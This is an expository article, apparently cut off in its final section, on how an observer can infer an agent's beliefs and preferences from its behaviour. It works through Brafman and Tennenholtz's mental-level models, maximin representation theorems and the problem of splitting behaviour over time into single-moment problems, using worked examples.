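# Inferring the Mental States of an Agent That Acts over Time by Splitting the Problem into Single Moments

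## What it means to ascribe beliefs and goals to an agent from its behaviour

To ascribe a mental state to an agent is to describe it as having certain beliefs and goals because that description accounts for what it does. People do this constantly, as when someone sees a neighbour waiting at a bus stop on a public holiday and concludes that the neighbour wants to go somewhere and believes the buses are running. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, animal, robot or computer program, and the observer is whoever does the ascribing. Artificial intelligence researchers began describing machines this way in the late 1970s, and in the 1990s the computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz gave the practice a mathematical form. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked how a system's program or physical make-up relates to its beliefs,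 and when one may treat a thing as having beliefs at all.

A single choice is often easy to explain, but a series of choices is harder because the agent learns as it acts, so the information it uses to choose keeps changing. An observer who explains each choice separately may infer a sequence of beliefs that no single agent would hold in that order. Much of the theory concerns when an observer can still safely consider one moment at a time.

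### Beliefs as a description

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair it. Neither condition requires anything inside the machine to look like a belief. McCarthy was therefore willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, though he held that such ascriptions are most useful for systems whose workings are mostly unknown.

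McCarthy gave several reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when one has its complete code, all of which concern the limits of the person describing it. A listing does not show the program's current state. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or the observer may not know the starting conditions. Ascribed beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. A programmer can also often find a fault by diagnosing a false belief before looking for the code that produced it.

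*Ascriptionism*, a 1983 draft note by McCarthy, gives an everyday example. A child says that the dog thinks the bone is in the child's left hand. The child has no definition of canine belief and would be puzzled if asked for one. The child ascribes the belief for the same reason a physicist ascribes entropy, which is that it helps explain what people observe even though nobody observes it directly. McCarthy concluded that looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for belief is a waste of effort. Beliefs explain behaviour only together with goals, through a "principle of rationality" that a creature does what it thinks will achieve its goals.

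Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, made a version of this principle the law of the knowledge level, a level of description one step above programs. An agent at this level has actions, goals and knowledge, and if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. Newell held that the knowledge level is as real as a computer's circuits. But it is radically incomplete as a guide to behaviour, which Newell illustrated with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows which door hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and she signals to her lover which one to open. We could not work out which door she chose from a complete account of her knowledge, because her goals conflict and nothing ranks them.

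The mathematics does not depend on whether ascribed beliefs are real, which is disputed, but it does depend on how much an observer can infer from behaviour alone, and the results on that question are discouraging. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating ascription as a perspective that an observer may choose to adopt. The observer knows which outputs a system gives after which inputs, but nothing about the system's internal state. The observer ascribes a mental state by naming an imaginary environment, and a success event that may occur in it, such that the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success. Every system admits some ascription of this kind. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a stronger result for deterministic systems, which always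 respond to the same history in the same way. For each of them, there is an imaginary environment in which its behaviour is the only best one.

This result rests on a simple construction, which ascribes to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an explanation will rarely, if ever, be fruitful, but it passes the formal test, so optimality for some goal and some belief cannot be what separates agents from everything else. The environment the system is said to believe in also need not resemble the real one. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, make the same point about a related formalism, in which an interpretation requires an agent's beliefs and goals to be consistent but not necessarily correct.

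An observer who wants an informative answer therefore needs more than the behaviour. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (1995), the observer starts with a description of the environment, the agent's utilities and its attitude to uncertainty, so only the agent's beliefs are unknown.

Most research on belief in artificial intelligence is about how to design a program that represents knowledge and changes its beliefs when new information arrives. Brafman and Tennenholtz instead describe an agent from the outside. The agent may have no explicit representation of beliefs, and what looks like a change of mind may be some intricate assembler routine. Any rule they propose for how beliefs change is therefore part of the observer's description, not advice to the agent.

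### Worlds, runs and protocols

Suppose a can is in one of three boxes, A, B or C. Opening A costs 1, opening B costs 2 and opening C costs 3. An agent opens boxes one after another until it finds the can. Its utility is minus the total cost. When it is unsure where the can is, it minimises the average cost over the locations it finds plausible. The observer knows all this, watches the agent open boxes, and wants to infer where the agent thought the can was.

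Brafman and Tennenholtz's framework divides such a system into an agent and an environment, each in some state at any moment. The agent's state is called its *local state*, written $l$, and it determines what information the agent has. In the box example, the local state is an ordered record of the boxes opened so far and what was in them, and the environment's state is the location of the can. $S$ is the set of pairs of local and environment states that can occur. It excludes, for example, a record of finding A empty paired with the can being in A.

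The *possible worlds* at a local state are the members of $S$ that are compatible with it:

$$PW(l) = \{w \in S : \text{the agent's local state in } w \text{ is } l\}.$$

At the start there are three, one for each box. Once the agent has found A empty there are two.

Taking action $a$ in world $w$ leads to the world $\tau(w,a)$, where $\tau$ is a deterministic transition function. The agent is therefore uncertain only about which world it is in. A modeller who needs chance events, or an environment that acts on its own, can include them in a richer description of the state. A *run* is a sequence of worlds $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_n$ that begins in one of the possible initial worlds and in which some action leads from each world to the next.

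A *protocol* is a function $P$ that gives an action $P(l)$ for every local state $l$, including states the agent will never be in. Because the action depends only on the local state, an agent must act the same way in two worlds it cannot tell apart. In the box example, there are ten local states before the can is found: one at the start, three after one empty box and six after two. If the agent never reopens a box, it has three options at the start, two after one empty box and one after two, which makes $3 \times 2^3 = 24$ protocols. But there are only six orders in which to open three boxes. An agent that opens A, then B, then C could be following any of four protocols, which differ in what it would have done after starting with B or with C. If the can is in A, the search ends when the agent opens A, so the observer sees only one choice.

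### Knowledge and belief

An agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every world in $PW(l)$. The actual world is always in that set, so whatever the agent knows is true. Knowledge in this sense does not depend on the agent's psychology, and an observer who understands the set-up can compute it from the local state without seeing the agent act. At the start of the search, the agent knows that the can is in one of the three boxes. After finding A and B empty, it knows that the can is in C.

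The observer has to infer the agent's beliefs. A *belief assignment* is a function $B$ that maps each local state $l$ to a non-empty set $B(l) \subseteq PW(l)$ of worlds that the agent treats as plausible. The agent believes whatever holds in all of them. If $B(l) = \{A, B\}$ at the start (naming each world by the box that holds the can), the agent believes that the can is not in C, but it does not know this and may be wrong. Three worlds have seven non-empty subsets, so an observer of the first move has seven candidate beliefs to choose from.

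Brafman and Tennenholtz also require every plausible world to be one that the agent could have reached by following its own protocol. An agent therefore cannot find a world plausible if that world conflicts with its own past actions. No world meets this condition at a local state that the protocol never reaches, so in practice the observer assigns beliefs only at the local states that the protocol can lead to.

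So far, the truth can fall outside $B(l)$, and the agent may eventually discover this. An agent that ruled out C at the start and then finds A and B empty has no plausible worlds left, although one possible world remains. The beliefs the observer should then ascribe to it depend on how beliefs at different moments are related.

### From beliefs to actions

An agent's beliefs affect its behaviour only through what it wants. A *utility function* $u$ assigns a number to each way a run might continue from the present world. It ranks whole futures because the value of trying an easy-to-open box depends on what the agent will have to do if the box is empty.

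If the agent knew which world it was in, it could compare protocols by the utility of the future that each would produce. When several worlds are plausible, each protocol has one utility for each of them, and Brafman and Tennenholtz call this list the protocol's *perceived outcome*. Suppose the agent finds all three locations plausible. Opening the boxes in the order A, B, C has utility $-1$ if the can is in A, $-3$ if it is in B and $-6$ if it is in C, so the perceived outcome is $(-1, -3, -6)$. The reverse order has the perceived outcome $(-6, -5, -3)$. The list leaves out worlds outside $B(l)$, so if only C is plausible, the two lists shrink to $(-6)$ and $(-3)$.

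To choose between lists, the agent needs a *decision criterion*, a function $\rho$ that takes a set of such lists and returns the most preferred ones. Maximin picks the list with the best worst case. The principle of indifference, which the agent with the boxes uses, picks the list with the best average. When all three locations are plausible, this agent prefers the order A, B, C, with an average cost of $10/3$, to the reverse order, with an average cost of $14/3$. When only C is plausible, it prefers the reverse order. If the agent used maximin instead and all three locations were plausible, it would be indifferent among all six orders, because each has a worst-case cost of 6. Any first move would then be compatible with that belief. An observer who attributes the wrong criterion to the agent can therefore misread its beliefs.

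The *agency hypothesis* ties the parts together. It is the assumption that at each state the agent follows a protocol that is best by its own beliefs, utilities and decision criterion. Writing $o(P,l)$ for the perceived outcome of protocol $P$ at $l$, the agent's actual protocol must satisfy

$$o(P,l) \in \rho\big(\{\,o(P',l) : P' \text{ is a possible protocol}\,\}\big)$$

at each local state that it reaches.

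Brafman and Tennenholtz give two reasons for modelling an agent as if it had beliefs and goals. Such models already help people predict one another, and people build machines for a purpose and on certain assumptions, so a machine can stand in for its designer and reflect the designer's goals and beliefs. These are fair reasons to try the hypothesis on a robot, but much weaker ones for trying it on a system that nobody designed. The utility function also raises an older worry. Newell saw that a complete ranking of outcomes would settle hard choices like the princess's, but he thought that positing one defeats the purpose, because the ranking then determines the action directly and the agent's knowledge of how its actions lead to its goals no longer explains it. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept the ranking, and in return they get a condition that an observer can check.

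The condition relates behaviour, beliefs, utilities and decision criterion. Given any three, an observer can look for values of the fourth that satisfy the condition. McGregor and colleagues note, drawing on the literature on revealed preference, that an observer cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without knowing its preferences. An agent that opens C first may be confident that the can is there, or it may lose the least utility by opening C, for reasons the observer has missed. Once the observer has fixed the utility lost by opening each box, only the agent's beliefs can explain its choice, and some behaviour has no explanation at all. For example, no belief could make sense of an agent with this utility function that gave up utility to open the same empty box twice.

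### One moment or many

The ascription problem comes in two sizes.

- **The static ascription problem.** Given an agent's local state $l$ and what it chooses there, find beliefs or preferences that explain the choice. If beliefs are the unknown, the answer is a single set $B(l)$ drawn from $PW(l)$.
- **The dynamic ascription problem.** Given what an agent does over a sequence of local states $l_0, l_1, \dots, l_n$ as its information changes, find beliefs or preferences that explain all of it. If beliefs are the unknown, the answer is a set for every local state in the sequence.

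Brafman and Tennenholtz's formal problem is dynamic. They look for a whole belief assignment that confirms the agency hypothesis when combined with the agent's protocol, utility function and decision criterion.

Suppose the agent opens B, finds it empty, and then opens A. One static problem is to find which of the seven candidate sets make B a best first box. Another is to find which of the three sets still available, $\{A\}$, $\{C\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, make A a best second box. The dynamic problem covers both choices together. It is harder than the two static problems only if the agent's beliefs after finding B empty must be related to its beliefs before. If they need not be, any answer to one static problem can be combined with any answer to the other, and the result would describe two unrelated agents as well as it describes one.

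The beliefs an observer must ascribe to an agent depend on whether the observer wants to explain its actions or predict them. To explain past actions, the observer needs beliefs only for the local states the agent has already passed through, and any beliefs that make each action a best choice will do. To predict an action, the observer needs beliefs for a local state in which the agent has not yet acted. Brafman and Tennenholtz divide prediction into three steps. The observer ascribes beliefs from the actions so far, revises them to reflect what the agent has since observed, and works out which action would look best to an agent with the revised beliefs. Explanation does not need the revision step, which works only if new beliefs depend systematically on old beliefs and new information.

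The observers in these theories also start with different amounts of information. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Such an observer has nothing left to predict, so ascription can only help it make sense of behaviour it already knows about. The observer in Lang (2004), *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, has seen only the part of a plan that the agent has carried out so far. Lang assumes that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, so it doesn't act for the observer's benefit. In one of his examples, the agent wants to reach place H in a small network. An observer who expects it to take the shortest route predicts that it will go to F first. When it goes to D and then G instead, the observer has to drop the original account of the agent's plan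 and now expects it to reach H through I.

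## Inferring beliefs and preferences at a single moment

An observer who knows an agent's utilities and decision criterion can find its beliefs at one moment by elimination. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat this as constraint satisfaction, which means finding values of an unknown that satisfy a set of rules. The unknown is the set $B(l)$ of worlds the agent finds plausible, and the rule is the agency hypothesis. For each candidate set, the observer works out what an agent with those beliefs would do and discards the set if the observed agent did something else.

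### Searching for beliefs that fit

The box example has seven candidate sets and three possible first moves. For each set, the table below gives the lowest average cost of a search that starts with each box. If the plausible locations are A and B, the best search that starts with A goes on to B and costs either 1 or 3, an average of 2. The best search that starts with B costs either 2 or 3, an average of 2.5.

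| Plausible locations | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | **1** | 3 | 4 |
| {B} | 3 | **2** | 5 |
| {C} | 4 | 5 | **3** |
| {A, B} | **2** | 2.5 | 5 |
| {A, C} | **2.5** | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| {B, C} | 4.5 | **3.5** | 4 |
| {A, B, C} | **3.33** | 3.67 | 4.33 |

Some choices reveal much more about an agent's beliefs than others. An agent that first opens A, the cheapest box, could hold any of the four beliefs that include A, which are more than half of the candidates. One that opens B first believes either {B} or {B, C}. One that opens C first must be sure that the can is in C, because no agent of this kind would open C at a cost of 3 while it still thought the can might be in A or B.

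When several sets fit, Brafman and Tennenholtz pick the *most general* one, which rules out the fewest worlds. For an agent that opens A first, this is {A, B, C}. The choice is a convention, because an agent that is certain the can is in A makes the same first move. An observer who ascribes {A, B, C} therefore avoids an unsupported assumption but does not learn that the agent is undecided.

Richer behaviour can narrow the candidates further. A path through open space can bend by any amount, so it carries more information than a choice among three boxes. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, a robot looks for a can at one of three positions, A, B and C, and can recognise it from two metres away. Its utility is 30 minus the distance it travels. The observer sees it set off along a path that keeps to the left, on the side of A and B. If the robot found only one position plausible, it would head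 straight there. If it found B and C plausible, it would steer more towards those two, and if it found all three plausible, it would take a more central line. The observer therefore concludes that the robot finds A and B plausible.

Even a full record of an agent's choices and their results may not be enough to determine its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents whose beliefs take the form of a causal model, a description of what causes what. The observer sees the agent's decisions, circumstances and utility, and assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed setting. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every frequency the observer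 could record under either treatment, but disagree about patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. For these patients, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80% in one model, while in the other the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. The observer therefore cannot tell from the record which model the system has, or which treatment it would think best for these patients.

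### Behaviour that maximin can explain

An observer who does not know an agent's utilities can first ask whether any utilities would explain what it does. Brafman and Tennenholtz answered this question for maximin in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996). They modelled their answer on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which gives conditions under which an agent chooses as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility.

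The agent in their theorem makes a single choice, so nothing here depends on how choices unfold in steps. It learns that the world belongs to some set, picks an action, and the episode ends. Any non-empty set of worlds can be its information, and its *policy* $P$ gives an action for each such set. Utility $u(a,s)$ depends on both the action $a$ and the world $s$. The policy has a *maximin representation* if there is some $u$ for which

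$$P(W) = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{s \in W} u(a,s)$$

for every set $W$ of worlds that the agent's information might leave open.

When there are only two actions, a policy has a maximin representation if and only if it is *closed under unions*. This means that whenever it gives the same action for two sets $U$ and $W$, it also gives that action for $U \cup W$. Every maximin policy is closed under unions. If $a$ has a better worst case than $a'$ on each of two sets, it also has a better worst case on their union, because the worst world for $a$ in the union lies in one of the two sets, and $a'$ does worse somewhere in that set. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved the converse.

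They illustrate the theorem with an agent that decides whether to wear a sweater:

| What the agent knows about the weather | Sweater? |
|---|---|
| Cold | Yes |
| OK | No |
| Hot | No |
| Cold or OK | Yes |
| Cold or hot | No |
| OK or hot | No |
| Nothing | No |

The proof, which appears in Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, is a recipe for building the utilities. Whatever the agent does when it knows the weather gets the top value, which is 3 because there are three worlds. The observer then has to put the three possible mistakes in order. When the weather may be cold or hot, the agent goes without a sweater, so it minds wearing one in the heat more than lacking one in the cold. When the weather may be cold or OK, it wears the sweater, so it minds lacking one in the cold more than wearing one when the weather is OK. Numbering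 the mistakes from the worst upwards gives these utilities:

| | Cold | OK | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No sweater | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Maximin with these values reproduces all seven choices. For example, if the weather may be cold or OK, the worst case is 2 with a sweater and 1 without.

The recipe would fail if the mistakes had no consistent order, but closure under unions prevents this when there are two actions. Suppose $a$ is better in worlds 1 and 3, and $a'$ is better in worlds 2 and 4. The agent picks $a$ when the world may be 1 or 2, $a'$ when it may be 2 or 3, and $a$ when it may be 3 or 4. The mistake in world 1 is then the worst, followed by those in worlds 2, 3, and 4. Picking $a'$ when the world may be 1 or 4 would contradict this order. Closure would then require $a'$ when all four worlds are possible, because the agent picks it for {1, 4} and for {2, 3}. But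 closure would also require $a$, because the agent picks that for {1, 2} and for {3, 4}, and no policy can satisfy both requirements.

With three worlds and two actions there are $2^7 = 128$ policies, and only 26 of them are closed under unions. The hypothesis that an agent uses maximin therefore rules out most behaviour, even when the observer knows nothing about the agent's utilities. This makes it more informative than the ascriptions of McGregor and colleagues, which can be made for any system. A utility function is also much shorter than the policy it explains. With 20 worlds and two actions, a full policy lists over a million choices, but a utility function needs only 40 numbers.

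Closure under unions may not be reasonable. It is stricter than the sure-thing principle, which covers only sets with no world in common. Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate, dislikes every other kind, and finds an unmarked bar. Alex would eat the bar if it had to be either Swiss or American, and likewise for Swiss or French, Swiss or German, and so on. Closure under unions then requires Alex to eat it when it could come from any of six countries, only one of which is Switzerland.

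An agent that chooses by average value may not do this. Suppose that eating a Swiss bar is worth 3, eating any other bar is worth $-2$, and leaving it is worth 0. If two countries are possible and one is Switzerland, eating the bar is worth 0.5 on average. If three are possible, again including Switzerland, the average is $-1/3$. This agent eats the bar in the first case and leaves it in the second, so it has no maximin representation.

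With the same numbers, if the agent eats the bar, there are two largest explanations and no single most general one. The belief that the bar is Swiss or American explains the choice, and so does the belief that it is Swiss or French, but the belief that it could be any of the three does not. This cannot happen under maximin, where the union of two sets that explain a choice also explains it.

Maximin ignores how many worlds count against an action. In their 2000 paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz relate this to a property called column duplication, which holds when an agent's preferences stay the same after it learns of another possible world in which every action does exactly as well as in some world it already thought possible. If there are endless copies of every world, closure under unions is equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus column duplication. Ignoring the number of worlds suits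 an agent that has no idea how likely anything is, but is hard to defend for one that has some idea.

#### More than two actions

With three or more actions, closure under unions is no longer enough, and the observer needs to know more about the agent. The 1996 theorem assumes that the observer knows how the agent ranks all its actions in every information state, including actions it would take only if the ones it prefers were unavailable.

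The second condition concerns what the agent minds most. Suppose that it prefers $a'$ to $a$ in world $s$ and $a$ to $a'$ in world $s'$. If it prefers $a'$ when the world could be either, it minds doing $a$ in $s$ more than doing $a'$ in $s'$. Brafman and Tennenholtz write this as $(s,a) < (s',a')$, and they use the same notation within a single world when the agent prefers $a'$ to $a$ there. They call the relation *transitive-like* if no chain of these comparisons, from $(s_1,a_1)$ to $(s_k,a_k)$, conflicts with the direct comparison of its two ends. If the agent prefers $a_k$ to $a_1$ in $s_1$ and has the opposite preference in $s_k$, it must therefore prefer $a_k$ when the world could be either. If the chain begins and ends in the same world, it must match the agent's ranking in that world.

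In one example, a person minds jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. The person also prefers walking to jogging when it is warm, and jogging to walking when it snows. The condition then requires the person to prefer walking to jogging when it might be either warm or snowing. If an agent is never indifferent between actions, its policy has a maximin representation exactly when it meets this condition and is closed under unions for every pair of actions.

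#### The criterion is also open

These theorems do not show that an agent uses maximin, because two other decision criteria can explain exactly the same policies if the observer chooses different utilities, as Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) proved in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*. An agent using *minmax regret* compares what each action yields in a world with the most that any action would yield there, and picks the action whose largest shortfall across worlds is smallest. *Competitive ratio*, which computer scientists use to judge algorithms that must act before they have all their input, uses the ratio of the two amounts instead of the difference.

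With known utilities, the criteria can lead to different choices. In the example below, from the same paper, four criteria each lead to a different action. Under *maximax*, the criterion of an optimist, the agent picks the action with the best possible result.

| World 1 | World 2 | Criterion that picks this action |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | Minmax regret |
| 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| 30 | 21 | Maximin |
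| 70 | 1 | Maximax |

An observer who knows these utilities can tell from a single choice which of the four criteria the agent uses, but one who can pick the utilities afterwards can never distinguish the first three.

The theorems don't cover some simple decision rules. Hurwicz's criterion, which scores an action by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, violates even the sure-thing principle. Suppose the weights are equal, one action yields 5, 5, 11 and 11 in four worlds, and another yields 0, 9, 0 and 20. The first action scores higher if only the first two worlds are possible (5 against 4.5) and also if only the last two are (11 against 10). But if all four are possible, the second scores higher (10 against 8).

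### Trading beliefs against utilities

The agent with the sweater has information but no beliefs, since every possible world counts in its decision. One way to add beliefs is to rank the worlds by plausibility and apply maximin only to the most plausible ones consistent with the agent's information. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that adding beliefs this way doesn't explain more behaviour.

Suppose a person going out knows only that the day will be dry ($s$) or wet ($s'$). Taking an umbrella ($a$) is worth 2 on a dry day and 3 on a wet one, and leaving it at home ($a'$) is worth 4 on a dry day and 1 on a wet one. Maximin over both kinds of day selects taking the umbrella, because its worst case is 2, compared with 1 for leaving it at home. If the person leaves it at home, the only explanation with these utilities is that the person finds a wet day implausible.

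Adding 4 to both utilities for a wet day makes them 7 with the umbrella and 5 without it. The umbrella's worst case is still 2, but the worst case without it is now 4, so maximin over both kinds of day recommends leaving it at home, without assuming that either kind is implausible. The umbrella is still the better choice if the day is sure to be wet. The two explanations therefore predict the same action in every information state, although in one the person has ruled out rain and in the other the person is happy when it rains.

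The general method works in the same way. Suppose that the utilities lie between 1 and $n$, and let $r(s)$ be the rank of world $s$, starting from 0 for the most plausible. The observer replaces $u$ with

$$u'(a,s) = n\,r(s) + u(a,s).$$

Every action now has a better outcome in a less plausible world than any action has in a more plausible one, so the worst case is always in one of the most plausible worlds that remain possible. A world in which everything turns out well doesn't affect a maximin choice, so an observer can always describe an agent that disregards a world as an agent that likes that world.

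Knowledge from outside the choice can help decide between explanations that fit it equally well. Most people who know what walking in the rain is like would reject the second explanation of the missing umbrella. The formal counterpart, in Brafman and Tennenholtz's 2000 paper, is to assign utility to outcomes, such as a sum of money, instead of to actions in particular worlds. Beliefs then affect behaviour. Suppose one bet pays £10 if the day is dry and another pays £10 if it is wet. The worst outcome of each is to win nothing, so an agent that applies maximin to both kinds of day is indifferent. An agent that finds only a dry day plausible prefers the first bet.

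This works only if £10 is worth as much on a wet day as on a dry one. Expected utility theory, in which beliefs are probabilities, has the same problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband has a serious neurological illness that has left him paralysed. She thinks that he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and she would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose that she would value it three times as much. When she considers a bet on his recovery, each pound she would win has a weight of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and each pound she would lose has a weight of 0.9. She therefore bets like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks he has a chance of

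$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.9} = 25\%.$$

Savage, who discussed a version of this example in letters with the game theorist Robert Aumann, thought the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas reports that some early theorists thought it hardly mattered, since both descriptions of the woman predict the same bets. But observers don't always want to know someone's beliefs in order to predict their choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

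Tsakas's solution is to use bets on something else. Suppose that the husband is in a drug trial, and the woman knows that he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she no longer cares which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment reveal her true probabilities. Suppose they show that she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. These figures average to 50% only if she thinks he has a 20% chance of recovery overall. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then $0.25 \times 0.2 / 0.5 = 10\%$, which her bets on recovery could not reveal. The observer has to offer the bets, though, so somebody who can only watch an agent has to get its utilities from another source.

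### One set of beliefs for every choice

An observer who fixes the utilities in advance loses one defense of maximin. In a standard objection to maximin, there are 100 possible worlds, and one action always yields 1, while another yields 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. Maximin picks the first action, which seems absurd. Brafman and Tennenholtz reply that utilities have no meaning apart from a decision criterion. If the observer inferred the utilities by assuming that the agent uses maximin, they already reflect how much the agent dreads the last world. An observer who took the utilities from prices or distances cannot give this reply and needs some other reason to think that the agent is so cautious.

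Once the utilities are fixed, the observer can ask whether one account of what the agent finds plausible explains its choices in every information state. In 1994, Brafman and Tennenholtz answered this question only for utilities of 0 and 1, which fit an agent that either reaches its goal or does not. Their 1997 paper covers other utilities, as long as no two are equal.

In the 1997 version, a relation between worlds represents the agent's beliefs, and $s < s'$ means that $s$ is more plausible than $s'$. The relation must contain no cycles, but it need not compare every pair of worlds. In each information state, the agent ignores every possible world that is less plausible than another possible world, and applies maximin to the rest.

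The person who left the umbrella at home shows how a choice can reveal part of this relation. Let $U$ be the known utility function. Suppose that an agent with policy $P$ prefers $a'$ to $a$ when the world could be $s$ or $s'$, although

$$U(a',s') < \min\{U(a,s),\,U(a,s')\} \quad\text{and}\quad U(a,s) < U(a',s).$$

The first inequality means that the agent, using maximin, would pick $a$ if it considered both worlds or only $s'$. The second means that it would pick $a'$ if it considered only $s$. The agent must therefore be ignoring $s'$, and Brafman and Tennenholtz write $s <_P s'$. With the original umbrella utilities, the inequalities are $1 < \min\{2, 3\}$ and $2 < 4$.

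They then give two conditions, the BEL axioms:

1. The relation $<_P$ has no cycles.
2. Suppose that the agent prefers $a$ to $a'$ in some information state. Take the possible worlds that the agent's choices do not show it to be ignoring there, and find the one in which $a'$ does worst. The agent must also prefer $a$ to $a'$ when it knows only that the world is this one or any other one of them.

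Brafman and Tennenholtz present the axioms as necessary and sufficient for a suitable belief relation to exist, but both claims need qualification. The axioms are sufficient if the agent also picks the better action whenever it knows which world it is in. Without this condition, an agent with only one possible world could satisfy both axioms by always taking the worse action, yet no belief could explain its behavior.

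The axioms are necessary if the agent's beliefs rank all the worlds, with ties allowed. If some worlds are uncompared, the second axiom can fail even though one belief relation explains everything. Take three worlds and two actions:

| | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| $a'$ | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose that the agent finds $r$ more plausible than $s$ and makes no other comparison. When the world could be $q$ or $s$, it considers both and prefers $a'$, whose worst case is 2 rather than 1. It also prefers $a'$ when it knows that the world is $r$. When all three worlds are possible, it ignores $s$ because $r$ is more plausible, and it prefers $a$, whose worst case over $q$ and $r$ is 4 rather than 3. None of its choices when only two worlds are possible reveals that it ignores $s$, so the second axiom assumes that it considers all three. Since $a'$ does worst in $s$, the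 axiom requires the agent to prefer $a$ when the world could be $q$ or $s$, but the agent prefers $a'$ in that case.

This agent also violates the sure-thing principle, since it prefers $a'$ on {$q$, $s$} and on {$r$} but not on all three worlds. Its policy is therefore not closed under unions, and no change of utilities could make it plain maximin over all possible worlds. The earlier result that beliefs add nothing when utilities can be chosen freely holds for complete rankings but can fail for incomplete ones.

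The first axiom has no such exception. Whenever $s <_P s'$, any belief relation that explains the choice must make $s$ more plausible than $s'$, so a cycle in the choices would force a cycle in the beliefs. To see how one can arise, consider a walker who can take a hat, an umbrella or a pair of boots, with these utilities:

| | Sun | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Umbrella | 4 | 8 | 2 |
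| Boots | 3 | 5 | 9 |

When the forecast is sun or rain, the walker takes the hat. A walker who applied maximin to both kinds of weather, or who believed it would rain, would take the umbrella, so this walker must be ignoring rain. When the forecast is rain or snow, the walker takes the umbrella, which makes sense only if the walker is ignoring snow. When the forecast is snow or sun, the walker takes the boots, which makes sense only if the walker is ignoring sun.

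Each choice has exactly one explanation, but no single belief relation can fit all three explanations. Sun would have to be more plausible than rain, rain more plausible than snow, and snow more plausible than sun. If the forecast left all three open, each kind of weather would be less plausible than another, leaving the walker with none to believe. A cycle like this needs at least three actions. With only two, each revealing choice requires the lower utility in the ignored world to be smaller than the lower utility in the other world, and utilities cannot keep falling around a cycle.

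The conflict depends on the observer having the right utilities. Suppose that in sun, rain and snow respectively, the hat is worth 9, 5 and 1 to the walker, the umbrella 1, 9 and 5, and the boots 5, 1 and 9. If the walker applies maximin over every kind of weather the forecast allows, they pick the hat, the umbrella and the boots in turn, and need not be ignoring anything. An observer who finds a cycle may therefore be watching an agent without coherent beliefs, or may have misjudged what the agent wants.

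The walker has only one forecast each morning, so an observer needs at least three mornings to find the cycle, and has to assume that the walker's preferences and sense of what is likely stayed the same throughout. The walker also couldn't get from one of the three forecasts to another by learning more about the same day's weather. Learning only removes possibilities, and moving from any of these forecasts to another would bring back a kind of weather that the first had ruled out.

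## Splitting behaviour over time into single-moment problems

To apply single-moment methods to an agent that makes several choices in one episode, an observer must first decide what the agent is choosing at each moment. It could be choosing a protocol for the rest of the episode, or only its next action. These two ways of dividing the same behaviour can lead to different beliefs.

### Two ways to cut

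Opening A costs 1, B costs 2 and C costs 3. The agent that minimises the average cost of finding the can opens A, finds it empty, and then opens C. If C were empty too, only B would be left, so the agent's search order is A, C, B.

Under the whole-protocol cut, the observer treats this order as something the agent chose at the start, and asks which beliefs make it the best order. Only beliefs that include A can explain why the agent opened A first:

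| Plausible locations at the start | Average cost of A, C, B | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 3.5 | 2 |
| {A, C} | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| {A, B, C} | 3.67 | 3.33 |

The agent's order is the best one for {A} and {A, C}, so these are the only beliefs that fit.

Under the next-action cut, the observer explains each move separately. Opening A is the best first move for all four sets in the table, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. After the agent finds A empty, the candidates are {B}, {C} and {B, C}. An agent that still thought the can might be in B would open B next, since opening B takes less effort than opening C. Only {C} therefore explains why the agent opens C second.

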